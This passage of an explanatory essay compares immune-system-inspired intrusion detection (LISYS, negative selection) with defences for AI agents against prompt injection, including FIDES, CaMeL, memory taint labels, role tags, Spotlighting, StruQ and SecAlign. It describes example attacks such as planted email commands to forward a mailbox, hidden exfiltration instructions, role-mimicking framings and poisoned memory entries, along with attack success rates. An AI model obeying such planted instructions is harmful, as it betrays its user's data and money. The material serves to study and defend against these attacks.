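This number is not a forecast, because few office computers use 500 services on every server they contact, and the formula again treats self as random. For the 3,900 distinct connections in the original LISYS data, the same formula gives about 120 million candidates per detector. Yet about 77% of LISYS's detectors had completed their training at any given time. Real connections, unlike random ones, share many digits, and LISYS tests each candidate against only four days of them.

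Michael Elberfeld and Johannes Textor later showed that a program can avoid the search altogether. A simpler kind of detector, which specifies a run of r digits at one position and ignores the rest of the string, illustrates the idea. A string sets off such a detector exactly when it contains a run that no self string has at that position. So the program can list the runs that occur in self at each position and check whether a new string contains any that aren't listed. For 200 binary self strings of length 32 with r = 8, each of the 25 positions has at most 200 runs, so the list has at most 5,000 entries. Elberfeld and Textor also found an efficient method for the r-contiguous rule.

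Their work answers the objection about computing time for both matching rules. It does not make detection more accurate, because the program flags the same strings a complete set of detectors would. Attacks that no valid detector could match still get through, and harmless but unfamiliar activity still causes false alarms.

### Holes

Some strings outside self, called holes, can't be detected, no matter how many detectors the program has. Garrett gives an example in *How Do We Evaluate Artificial Immune Systems?* with r = 4 and the self strings 00111100 and 11111111. The string 00111111 is not in self, but it shares its first six digits with the first self string and its last six with the second. Every run of four digits lies within one of these stretches, so any detector that matched the new string would also match a self string, and the program would already have discarded that detector.

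The same thing can happen with network connections. LISYS's basic format puts the local computer's address first, then the remote computer's address, then the service. Suppose a secretary's computer normally fetches mail from an outside server, and an administrator's computer normally logs in to that server remotely. An intruder uses the secretary's computer to log in to the server. The combination is new, but with r = 12, each run of 12 digits in it also occurs in one of the two normal connections, so no valid detector can match it.

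Forrest and colleagues had already warned that a virus assembled from pieces of the protected program would escape detection, though they thought it would be very difficult to write. As a remedy, they suggested cutting the data into different lengths on different computers. In LISYS, each computer instead scrambles the digits in its own way before matching, so a hole on one machine may not be a hole on another. Hofmeyr and Forrest found that this improved detection of strings similar to self by up to a factor of three, but Glickman and colleagues found no significant change in average performance on their later data.

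Holes are also useful, as Stibor points out. No training period includes every harmless connection, and a detector that flagged every unseen string would be equivalent to the simple list, which raised 101.7 false alarms a day. When the secretary has a good reason to log in to the server for the first time, the same hole that would hide an intruder prevents a false alarm. Scrambling the digits can close the hole, but then the secretary's login and the intruder's may both set off an alarm, because nothing in the string distinguishes them.

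### Comparison with statistical methods

Statisticians already had methods for learning from normal examples alone and flagging whatever looks different. Stibor complained that researchers kept comparing versions of negative selection with each other instead of with these methods. He compared them on KDD Cup 1999, a public collection of network records, using 41 properties of each connection. Negative selection detected less than 3% of attacks. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the normal examples, and a Parzen window, which estimates how densely normal examples lie around a new example, each detected over 99.7%.

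However, he was testing a later variant, in which each record is a point in space and each detector is a sphere that contains no normal points. Spheres cover space badly when there are many dimensions. In 41 dimensions, the largest sphere that fits inside a cube fills less than 10^−21 of the cube's volume. The program's estimate of its coverage was also too high, so it stopped after generating fewer than two detectors on average. On small data sets with few dimensions, the same variant did about as well as the statistical methods or better.

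The near-total failure on network records is therefore weak evidence about LISYS, which matched binary strings. The false alarm rates in this comparison are not very informative either, because the normal records in the test were the ones the methods had trained on. That overlap does not explain the very low detection rate, which was a serious problem for anyone hoping to use the sphere version on detailed traffic.

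Garrett looked more broadly at artificial immune systems, which are programs that imitate some mechanism of immunity. He asked whether each kind differed from existing methods, and whether it could do something better, faster or in a way that nothing else could. He did not count biological inspiration as evidence of difference, because two programs with different inspirations can be mathematically identical. He concluded that all the main kinds largely met his criteria, but only two kinds met both with any certainty.

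### Changing habits

A network's normal traffic changes whenever somebody joins the staff, installs a program or starts dealing with a new company. LISYS adapts by constantly replacing old detectors with new ones trained on recent traffic. When Glickman and colleagues froze the detectors after 30 days of training, the system raised more false alarms than a version that had the same training period but kept replacing its detectors.

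An attacker can also exploit continual retraining. If a hostile connection occurs often enough, it will eliminate every new detector that matches it, and LISYS will treat it as normal. Hofmeyr and Forrest accept this as a consequence of assuming that self is frequent and nonself is rare. They also note that a patient attacker can avoid an alarm by making too few connections to reach the required number of matches. Unlike a fetus in the womb, a working network has no protected period in which to learn what is normal.

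Slower retraining would make it harder for an attacker's connections to become familiar, but it would also prolong the false alarms that follow when legitimate users change their habits. No retraining speed avoids both problems, because the program detects only that a connection has become common and has no information about who made it common.

### Addresses without origin

LISYS treats the addresses it reads as more digits to match, and it raises an alarm only when a combination of addresses and service is unusual. It is not a provenance-based defence, because it has no record of who controls a computer or whether the network's owner trusts them.

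A public web server receives connections from strangers all day, and nearly all of them are harmless. A strict test of origin would reject these visitors, while a test of harm would admit most of them. LISYS could not do either reliably, because the visitors were always new and it had no stable pattern to learn, so Hofmeyr and Forrest had to remove the web servers' ordinary traffic from the data.

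The opposite case is a trusted company whose computer an attacker has taken over. If the attacker uses the same service the company used, the two addresses and the service are unchanged, so LISYS records the same 49 digits as before. No detector that survived training on the old connection can match the new one, even though the attacker's purpose is hostile.

Hofmeyr and Forrest use "nonself" in two senses that are easy to confuse. They first define it as whatever is harmful to the body, with self as whatever is harmless. But when they turn to the network, they define self as the connections that occur frequently, so nonself comes to mean rare connections. Glickman and colleagues state the underlying assumption more explicitly. Anomaly detection works well if unusual events tend to be security violations, and specialists disagree about how often they are.

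## Tracking where data came from with labels outside the model

Information-flow control is a way of keeping the record of origin that LISYS lacked. Software labels each piece of data as it enters a system, passes the label on to anything computed from that data, and checks the label before allowing an action. In an AI agent, the program around the model holds the labels. A planted email may sway the model, but it can't change its own label. (Developers also mark each speaker's role inside the text that the model reads, but the model can misread those marks.)

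### Labels and how they combine

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, pointed out that most computers controlled who could open a file but not where its contents went. Someone allowed to read a secret file might copy it into a public one. She proposed giving every file or variable a security class, specifying which classes may flow into which, and working out a class for every result. A result takes the least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as each of its inputs, so a report drawn from a public file and a secret one is secret.

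Kenneth Biba used similar labels for integrity, meaning protection from improper changes, in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Integrity needs separate labels because data that anyone may read can still need protection from improper changes. Biba's example was a database of interstate roads that many people might consult but that military logistics would depend on in an emergency. An attacker could damage such data directly, or indirectly by feeding bad data to a program with permission to change it. Under one of Biba's rules, the low-water mark policy, a program's integrity level drops to the lowest level of anything it has read. The program can then change only data at that level or below.

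An agent can use both kinds of label. The simplest integrity labels are trusted (T) and untrusted (U), ordered T ⊑ U, which means that trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may, but not the reverse. With ⊔ as the symbol for combining labels, the rule is

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

In taint tracking, a result inherits labels from its inputs. One untrusted input makes the result untrusted. A confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one email, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

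### How FIDES works

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft that uses these labels. It works in five steps:

1. **Label the inputs.** By default, FIDES treats the developer's instructions and the user's request as trusted and public. Each tool attaches labels to the data it returns, and can label fields separately. An email's timestamp may be trusted while its body is not.
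2. **Pass the labels on.** It is hard to tell which part of a context influenced a model's output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything the model read. A tool's result takes the combined label of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool used.
3. **Check each tool call.** Before a consequential action, such as a payment, FIDES checks that the model chose the action in a trusted context. Before a tool sends data out, FIDES can also check that every recipient is allowed to read it.
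4. **Hide untrusted data.** If a tool's result would make the context untrusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
5. **Let a second model read it.** The main model can send a question about a variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.

The first three steps enforce the policy, but an agent that used only these steps could do very little after reading its first email. Steps 4 and 5 let it keep working, following a two-model pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

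The main model can also open a variable and read the contents, but doing so makes its context untrusted. That is too great a drawback when the agent needs only a small fact. Suppose a user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar event. The main model needs some information from the emails to choose its next step.

FIDES handles this by using software to restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed format, in this case yes or no. That answer carries one bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the main model read it and still create events. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. FIDES records the format as part of the label, so the policy can permit an untrusted yes or no while rejecting untrusted free text.

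### Summarising emails for a manager

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to their manager. One email contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. If the main model reads the emails itself, its context becomes untrusted, and a strict rule against consequential actions in an untrusted context blocks the message to the attacker. The rule also blocks sending the summary to the manager, because the model chose both actions in the same untrusted context.

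With variables, the agent can finish the job:

1. The main model calls the email tool. FIDES puts the untrusted bodies into a variable, `#emails`.
2. The main model sends `#emails` to the quarantined model with a request for a summary. The quarantined model reads the planted instruction but has no tool for sending mail. FIDES stores its answer as `#summary`, with an untrusted label.
3. The main model calls the send tool with the manager's address and `#summary` as the body. FIDES inserts the text just before the message goes out.

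The main model chose the action from the user's request, and it also chose the recipient, provided the manager's address came from a trusted source such as the user's own contacts. The call therefore passes the check even though the body is untrusted. The summary could still fail a check on who may read the data, because the manager may not have received the original emails. In the experiments, the policy for sending mail allowed the summary to be sent anyway if the decision to send came from a trusted context, on the grounds that the user had asked for it.

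Costa and colleagues note that an attacker can still spoil the summary, since an email might instruct the quarantined model to return an empty one. A stricter policy could also require the message body to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a summary of outside mail.

In the earlier bill-paying example, the request to forward the mailbox (B) would stay inside a variable in the same way. The main model could read the user's own note on payment terms (C) directly. The supplier's portal notice (A) is harder to handle because, although the main model could receive a yes-or-no answer about whether a bill requires a login, the portal's address would still come from an untrusted email.

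### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 malicious ones. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent without defences, and 20 succeeded against a rival defence in which the model discards unneeded tools at the start of a task. FIDES stopped every attack when its policy checks were on. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded because the main model could open untrusted variables and continue the task.

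The researchers reached these counts by inspecting the attacks that AgentDojo recorded as successful and removing those they considered misjudged or harmless. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on. The researchers also excluded attacks that only change what the user reads, such as one that makes a travel assistant praise a particular place.

The result depends heavily on the labels. The team marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so the labels were fitted to the attacks. The result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but little evidence that a company would label its own data correctly. Attackers who adapted to this defence would gain little from better wording, since the checks don't depend on the model resisting it. They would do better to look for a wrongly labelled source.

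The cost in utility was considerable. These are the shares of tasks completed without any attack, using OpenAI's o1 model:

| Environment | No defence | Labels and checks only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Simple average | 84.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

The 16% gain the paper highlights is the difference between the last two columns. FIDES's task completion rate was about 23 percentage points lower than an undefended agent's. With GPT-4o, the three averages were about 84%, 42% and 50%, so the stronger reasoning model made better use of the variables than GPT-4o did. Current models would probably do better, but they could not complete tasks that the policy forbids.

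Many of the banking tasks were like this. The user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the check blocks the payment. Travel was the exception because its policies let many tools run in an untrusted context as long as they leaked nothing. Hiding data there mostly made the tasks harder.

### Asking the user less often

Many commercial agents already ask the user to approve consequential actions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because they required FIDES to finish without help, while the agents it was compared with would, in practice, keep stopping to ask for approval. A better comparison would count how often each agent interrupts the user.

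Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, adds three things to FIDES. The main model sees the labels and policies, so it can plan around them. It has to give a justification before opening a variable. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

On AgentDojo with o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed an average of 19.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 36.8. PRUDENTIA also completed slightly fewer tasks with that model (73.2% versus 75.7%). The reduction in approvals was much smaller with o3-mini, where FIDES needed only 18.8.

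Kolluri and colleagues also tested WASP, a benchmark in which an agent browses imitations of GitLab and Reddit. Between 15% and 61% of attacks diverted an ordinary agent, depending on the model and site, while none diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. But the legitimate tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires the agent to act on anything it reads.

These results assume that users approve legitimate requests and reject attacks. Each decision matters more with endorsement, because it covers the whole email. If an attacker adds an eleventh job to the email, a user who endorses the email without reading to the end also approves the attacker's job.

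### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues also published in 2025, keeps the main model further from outside data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes the design. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text in a required format. The software labels every value with its origin and permitted uses, and a policy function for each tool checks those labels before the tool runs.

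Kolluri and colleagues say the main difference between CaMeL and FIDES is that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, while the main model in FIDES can read a variable's contents and change its plan, though its context then becomes untrusted. Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. They also criticise the cost of running two models and the work of maintaining a policy for every tool, since a large company could need hundreds of policies.

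*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the two-model pattern in another way, by allowing the model that reads untrusted data to have tools. Labels restrict which tools it can call after reading the data.

### What the guarantee leaves open

If the labels and policies are right, these designs guarantee that untrusted text can't cause an action the policy reserves for trusted contexts, however persuasive the text is. Microsoft recommends assuming that an attacker or a model's mistake could trigger anything the agent can do for its user. A check outside the model is valuable because it still works when the model has been fooled.

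The guarantee depends on correct initial labels. In the Sentry attack, labeling data by tool alone would have marked the fake error reports as trusted. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a similar mistake by routing false information through a trusted tool. The attack success rate was 100% when the information inherited the tool's trust level and zero when it kept the label of its original source.

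Costa and colleagues reply that software can infer many labels. For instance, mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, and an email's recipients indicate who may read it. They also suggest that a detector could upgrade an untrusted document after scanning it, though they warn that relying on detectors may weaken the guarantee. In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature for developers. Microsoft acknowledges in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that this version treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. The company is considering the opposite default, which would be safer but would block more legitimate work until developers labelled their tools.

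FIDES and CaMeL both treat the user's request as safe, but a user can paste in text that an attacker wrote. Tallam and Miller propose screening requests and giving uploaded documents their own label.

Tasks whose next step depends on outside data remain difficult. The designers propose fixed formats and endorsement for these tasks, but a fixed list of options works only if someone has thought of the right option beforehand, and endorsement requires a user who can judge the data.

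Over-tainting, where a label spreads so widely that it blocks harmless work, is an old problem. Biba wrote that under the low-water mark policy a program could block its own work by reading something of low integrity, and that the only remedy was to restart it. Microsoft reports the same behaviour in its release, where one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it.

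Variables are the main remedy in FIDES. Costa and colleagues also point to methods that estimate which messages influenced an answer, so that the answer doesn't have to inherit every label in the context. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes Agent-Sentry, a system that checks whether untrusted sources influenced particular arguments of a sensitive call. Such methods reduce false alarms, but a wrong estimate may let an untrusted influence through.

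An agent can also follow every rule and still make a bad decision. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to book a hotel if its rating is above 4. FIDES has the quarantined model read the untrusted reviews and answer whether the rating is high enough, and the main model books the hotel if the answer is yes. A yes-or-no answer can't carry an instruction, but someone could plant false reviews to change it from no to yes and cause the agent to spend the user's money. True reviews could also mislead the agent if they came only from the hotel's happiest guests.

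Costa and colleagues exclude attacks that only alter text, though they suggest showing users when text is labelled untrusted, or requiring trusted text where it matters. Kolluri and colleagues exclude ordinary model errors, which is reasonable for a defence against hijacking, but a user may lose as much money to such an error as to a hijacking.

The confidentiality guarantee also has a gap, because FIDES restricts only explicit flows. Denning distinguished explicit flows, in which a program copies information, from implicit ones, in which its behavior reveals information. For example, if a secret is a number and an agent fetches a web page that many times, the page's owner can learn the secret by counting visits. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking both kinds of flow would rule out nearly every outward action after the agent had read anything secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects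 that restricting only explicit flows protects least where data and control are interchangeable, and that an attacker can leak information efficiently through control. The objection is strong for agents, since they routinely choose their next action based on what they read.

### Labels and memory

The false bank details (D) test whether data keeps its label when the assistant saves it. If the assistant copied them from an email into its notes as plain text, nothing in the note would show that they came from outside. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, argue that planners like FIDES allow this because they enforce labels during planning but don't preserve them when the model writes a new memory entry. Digitally signing the note wouldn't help, because the signature would only confirm that the assistant wrote it.

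The gap is more in the software than in the theory. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, a tool that writes data also updates the label on the place it writes to. A memory tool that followed the model would save the note as untrusted, and the label would still be there when the assistant read the note weeks later.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) sets out such a rule. A session becomes tainted when the agent reads outside content or retrieves a tainted note. Every note saved after that is tainted, and a tainted session can't send data out. It follows that a planted note can't cause the agent to send data in a later session. The session that saved the note had already read the attacker's content, so the note is tainted, and retrieving it taints the later session.

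This makes over-tainting worse, because one session can taint many others. Biba considered a version of his policy in which both files and programs drop to the lowest level they have touched, and warned that everything might end up at the lowest level.

Ouyang and Hou try to avoid this by recording which earlier entries influenced each new one and how strongly. The untrusted label passes only along links above a chosen strength, and the software refuses sensitive actions that rest on an untrusted entry. In a scripted test with three kinds of memory attack, signatures alone stopped one kind, while their system stopped all three. They did not test attackers who adapt to the threshold, and setting it is difficult. In one of their scenarios, the first link has a strength of 0.9 and each later link is 0.7 times as strong as the one before. The fifth link then has a strength of

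0.9 × 0.7^4 ≈ 0.22

A threshold of 0.30 would catch false details after one rewrite but lose the label by the fifth. A lower threshold keeps the label longer but also spreads it to notes that barely depend on outside data.

Another approach is to ask the user. In *PerMIT* (2026), an untrusted note becomes trusted only if the software displays it and the user confirms it. The software then makes a trusted copy of exactly the text it displayed. In the bank details example, this works if the user checks the account number with the supplier, but a user who confirms it out of habit gives the false details a trusted label.

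Labels also help with cleanup after an attack is discovered. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted 30 bad entries in an agent's memory and compared seven ways of cleaning it. They scored each method on whether it removed the bad entries, kept the useful ones and stopped the bad ones from returning. Deleting entries that came from untrusted sources did best, scoring 0.64, while a set of detectors that examined the content scored 0.036. The detectors look for suspicious commands and leaked secrets, but many of the planted entries were plausible but false statements, such as incorrect bank details.

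## Whether the model itself can tell who is speaking

FIDES keeps its record of origin in software that the model can't change. In another approach, developers tell the model where each piece of text came from and train it to give some sources less authority. This requires no policy for each tool. It could also handle inputs that strict labels block, such as the supplier's portal notice (A), because the model can consider a useful outside instruction instead of never seeing it. But it protects the user only if the source of a text strongly and reliably affects what the model does.

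### Role tags and the instruction hierarchy

Early users of language models typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts so that the model would answer a question instead of continuing the text. Developers later replaced these words with role tags, special markers that the surrounding software inserts. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists five standard roles: the developer's standing instructions (the "system" role), the user, the model's private reasoning, its answers, and tool output. When an email assistant fetches a message, the software puts tool tags around it. The model then reads the tags and the message as one sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text.

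A model treats a tag as authoritative only if it has been trained to. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed training them to defer to the higher-ranked source when two instructions conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the original work used three ranks and trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of conflicts. The 2026 paper extends the scheme to five ranks and penalises the model more for more serious violations.

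Ordinary training has a similar effect. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that in most training conversations the model follows the system text, so it learns to treat that role as authoritative even without special examples. Correct tagging therefore matters a great deal, because any text under a privileged tag has more influence on the model.

Even a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would have trouble with some inputs. The rule applies when instructions conflict, but the instruction to buy a licence in the fake documentation for coding agents was presented as part of the user's task. Role tags also don't always show who wrote an input. A supplier's email, the user's notes (C) and the false bank details in memory (D) could all reach the model with the same tag, as tool output.

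### Marking and separating outside text

Spotlighting makes the source of a text more obvious to the model. In the simplest version that *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes, the developer puts a symbol before and after a document and tells the model never to obey anything in between. In another version, datamarking, the software inserts a marker throughout the document so that every part shows its source. *RAISED* (2026) explains that developers can apply the first version to agents by wrapping each tool result. They can also repeat the user's task after each result.

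Google tried a version of Spotlighting on Gemini, inserting a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the phrases that triggered an attack. This made the planted command harder for the model to recognize as a command. Spotlighting is instead meant to let the model read the command easily but ignore it because of where it came from.

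*StruQ* (2024) uses both markers and training. A front end separates the developer's prompt from outside data with reserved markers, and a filter deletes any copies of those markers from the data so an attacker can't fake the boundary. *StruQ* then trains the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it.

*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the front end and the filter but changes the training to preference optimisation, as described in *May I have your Attention?* (2025). Each training example pairs an answer that follows the trusted instruction with one that follows the planted instruction, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second.

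Both methods stopped nearly all handwritten attacks in their first tests. StruQ was weaker against attacks that a computer finds by searching for effective strings of characters, and SecAlign cut their success rate by more than a factor of four. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) then tested both on a wider range of tasks. The computer-generated attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against StruQ on two benchmarks, and 72% against SecAlign on one of them. These models were small by current standards, and the figures are weak evidence about today's agents. But they show that a model can learn to resist the attacks in one test without learning a general rule about sources.

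### Identical text under different tags

Ye and colleagues used probes to measure more directly how a model represents the source of a text. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They trained the probes on passages of ordinary web text, with each passage wrapped in all five kinds of tag. The wording was the same under every tag, so a probe could learn only the effect of the tags. Normal conversations would not have worked as training data, because text under user tags usually also sounds like a user, and a probe could have learned to detect either property.

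For each token t, with activations h_t, the probe gives a probability for each role. The researchers call the probability of the user role "Userness":

Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

They first tried the probes on a short conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When they put the whole conversation under user tags, the reasoning still scored 85% for the reasoning role and only 2% for the user role. The probes had learned from tags alone, yet they responded to the style of the text, which suggests that the model represents tag and style in much the same way.

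The team then tested four open models on 200 real conversations, moving text that users had written into tool tags. This roughly matches an attack that plants a user-like command in a web page. If tags determined the result, Userness should have dropped to about zero. Instead, it stayed between 76% and 88%, and the score for the tool role never went above 20%.

The scores also predicted whether attacks worked. One set of attacks imitated the style of a model's own reasoning. When another model rewrote the planted text to remove that style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

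A second experiment used a more typical hijacking. An agent had to summarise a web page in which the researchers had hidden a command to send out a private file. The command never changed, but they surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which claimed it came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Framings that claimed the command came from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Even among those framings, higher Userness went with more successful attacks, so the claim alone does not explain the pattern.

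Ye and colleagues' experiments make a good case that style often outweighs the role tag when the two conflict, but they don't establish the stronger conclusion that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. A linear probe picks up one pattern in the activations, and the model could store the true tag somewhere the probe doesn't reach. *When Context Gets Root* also cites attacks that work by forging role tags, which suggests that tags have some influence. The four models tested were also fairly small, at 20 to 120 billion parameters.

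### Recognising an attack without resisting it

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) adapts the role probes to two other open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, and compares the probes with four other ways of reading a model's internals. The comparison used 2,000 attacks on each model and 1,000 harmless inputs. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

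| Method | What it measures | Qwen: successful attacks | Qwen: failed attacks | Gemma: successful attacks | Gemma: failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | Resemblance to system text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | Presence of a planted instruction | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

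The role probe separated successful attacks from harmless inputs better than it did failed attacks, as Ye and colleagues' theory predicts, although the difference on Gemma was small. The probe measured resemblance to the system role, whereas the original hijacking experiment measured resemblance to the user role. Attention Tracker, which measures whether the model's attention has shifted from the user's instruction to the planted one, did better than the role probe.

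PIShield showed the opposite pattern. It was trained to notice planted instructions, and it was best at detecting the attacks that failed. A plausible explanation is that models have learned to resist the most recognisable attacks.

However, a model that notices an attack may still not resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of the small model Qwen3-8B that examined 634 steps where a probe had correctly detected a planted instruction. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend against it. Some hijackings may therefore happen because the model perceives the source but fails to act on it, and better perception alone would not prevent those.

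### Enforced labels and imitation

FIDES would stop the request to forward the whole mailbox (B) however the attacker worded it, because its software enforces the untrusted label. A role tag would also correctly mark the email as tool output, but the tag is only one of many influences on what the model writes next. The attacker wrote the email and so controls most of the others.

This resembles molecular mimicry by microbes. A T cell responds to the shape of a fragment, and a model responds partly to the style of a sentence, so a good imitation can mislead either. Resisting imitations can also do harm. An immune response to a mimic can damage the body's own tissue, and Ye and colleagues argue that a model trained to treat anything resembling a dangerous upload as suspicious would have to treat its user's genuine upload requests the same way.

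Unlike the immune system, which has only a fragment's shape to go on, an agent's software has a record that a message came from the mailbox, and developers can choose to enforce rules based on that record outside the model. Imitation is also much easier for an attacker, who can rewrite an email in seconds, than for a microbe, which has to evolve an altered protein and still survive with it.

### How well current models resist

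The leading models have nevertheless become much harder to hijack. Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 in its September 2026 system card. One test used a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, with 1,804 attacks from public competitions in 37 scenarios. The attacks are meant to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as deleting data or sending money, while it writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen.

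Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 1.0% of the time when the attacker had 15. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Anthropic turned off its special protections against injection for this test, while the other developers' models ran through their public interfaces, which may include such protections.

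VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 and Meta's Llama models, and found that the companies differ in ways that make quick comparisons misleading. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan test in which attacks on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had success rates as high as 92%. Opus 4.5 did better, but attacks on it still succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

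How well a model resists hijacking also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 hijacking attempts in a restricted coding test. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts produced at least one success 78.6% of the time.

### Better perception or familiar attacks

Ye and colleagues describe two reasons a model might resist a planted command. With role perception, the model ignores the command because it came from a tool, whatever the wording. With attack memorisation, it refuses because the command resembles attacks from its training. Either would make old attacks rarely succeed, but only role perception should also protect against new ones. Ye and colleagues think current models rely on memorisation.

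Anthropic's card contains some good evidence for this, in a test that kept the scenarios the same and changed the attacker. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It then built a stronger version, with longer training on more varied attacks. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded without Anthropic's special protections:

| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker |
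|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, with reasoning | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Sonnet 5, without reasoning | 0.15% | 40.3% |
| Opus 5, with reasoning | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Fable 5.1, with reasoning | 9.3% | 56.9% |

The planted text came from an outside source in both tests. If the models had been ignoring it for that reason, a more skilful attacker should have gained little. Anthropic calls the second test highly permissive because the attacker practises on the same scenarios it will face, which real attackers can seldom do. That is a good reason not to treat 90.9% as a forecast, but it doesn't explain why the content of the attacks mattered so much.

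Fable 5.1 may be an exception. Anthropic's safety classifiers redirect some requests to older models, usually because the requests look related to hacking. All the stronger attacker's successes came from requests that an older model, Opus 4.8, had answered. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. This could mean that Fable 5.1 is better at recognizing sources, but the classifiers had already diverted about 64% of requests, and the remaining attacks may have been the weaker ones. Gray Swan also trained the first attacker against earlier Claude models. If it did the same with the stronger one, that attacker was never trained to exploit Fable 5.1's particular weaknesses.

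New attacks also seem to have raised the attack success rates on the public benchmark. The Decoder reports that when Opus 5 came out, the rate against it was 2.0% with 15 attempts. In the September card it was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. The rate against Fable 5 rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. Anthropic had also started including redirected requests, but it found that redirection didn't make models less robust on this benchmark.

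A model might also resist an instruction because it judges the requested action harmful, rather than because of the instruction's source or familiar wording. The attacks in the Gray Swan scenarios all aim at harmful actions, so the results can't rule out this explanation. Researchers could separate the explanations by planting harmless instructions as well. If a web page asked for a cheerful greeting in the summary, a model that goes by source would ignore the request, while a model that goes by harm would probably add the greeting.

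## The danger model in immunology and its critics

The amendments to Burnet's theory changed the conditions for an immune response but kept foreignness as its target. In *Tolerance, Danger, and the Extended Family* (1994), Polly Matzinger, an immunologist at the US National Institutes of Health, proposed abandoning that target. She credited the idea to a colleague, Ephraim Fuchs. They held that the immune system responds to danger, which Matzinger later defined as anything that causes tissue stress or destruction. The danger model is immunology's nearest counterpart to a behaviour-based defence, because it sorts microbes and tissues by what they do to the body.

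### Four premises

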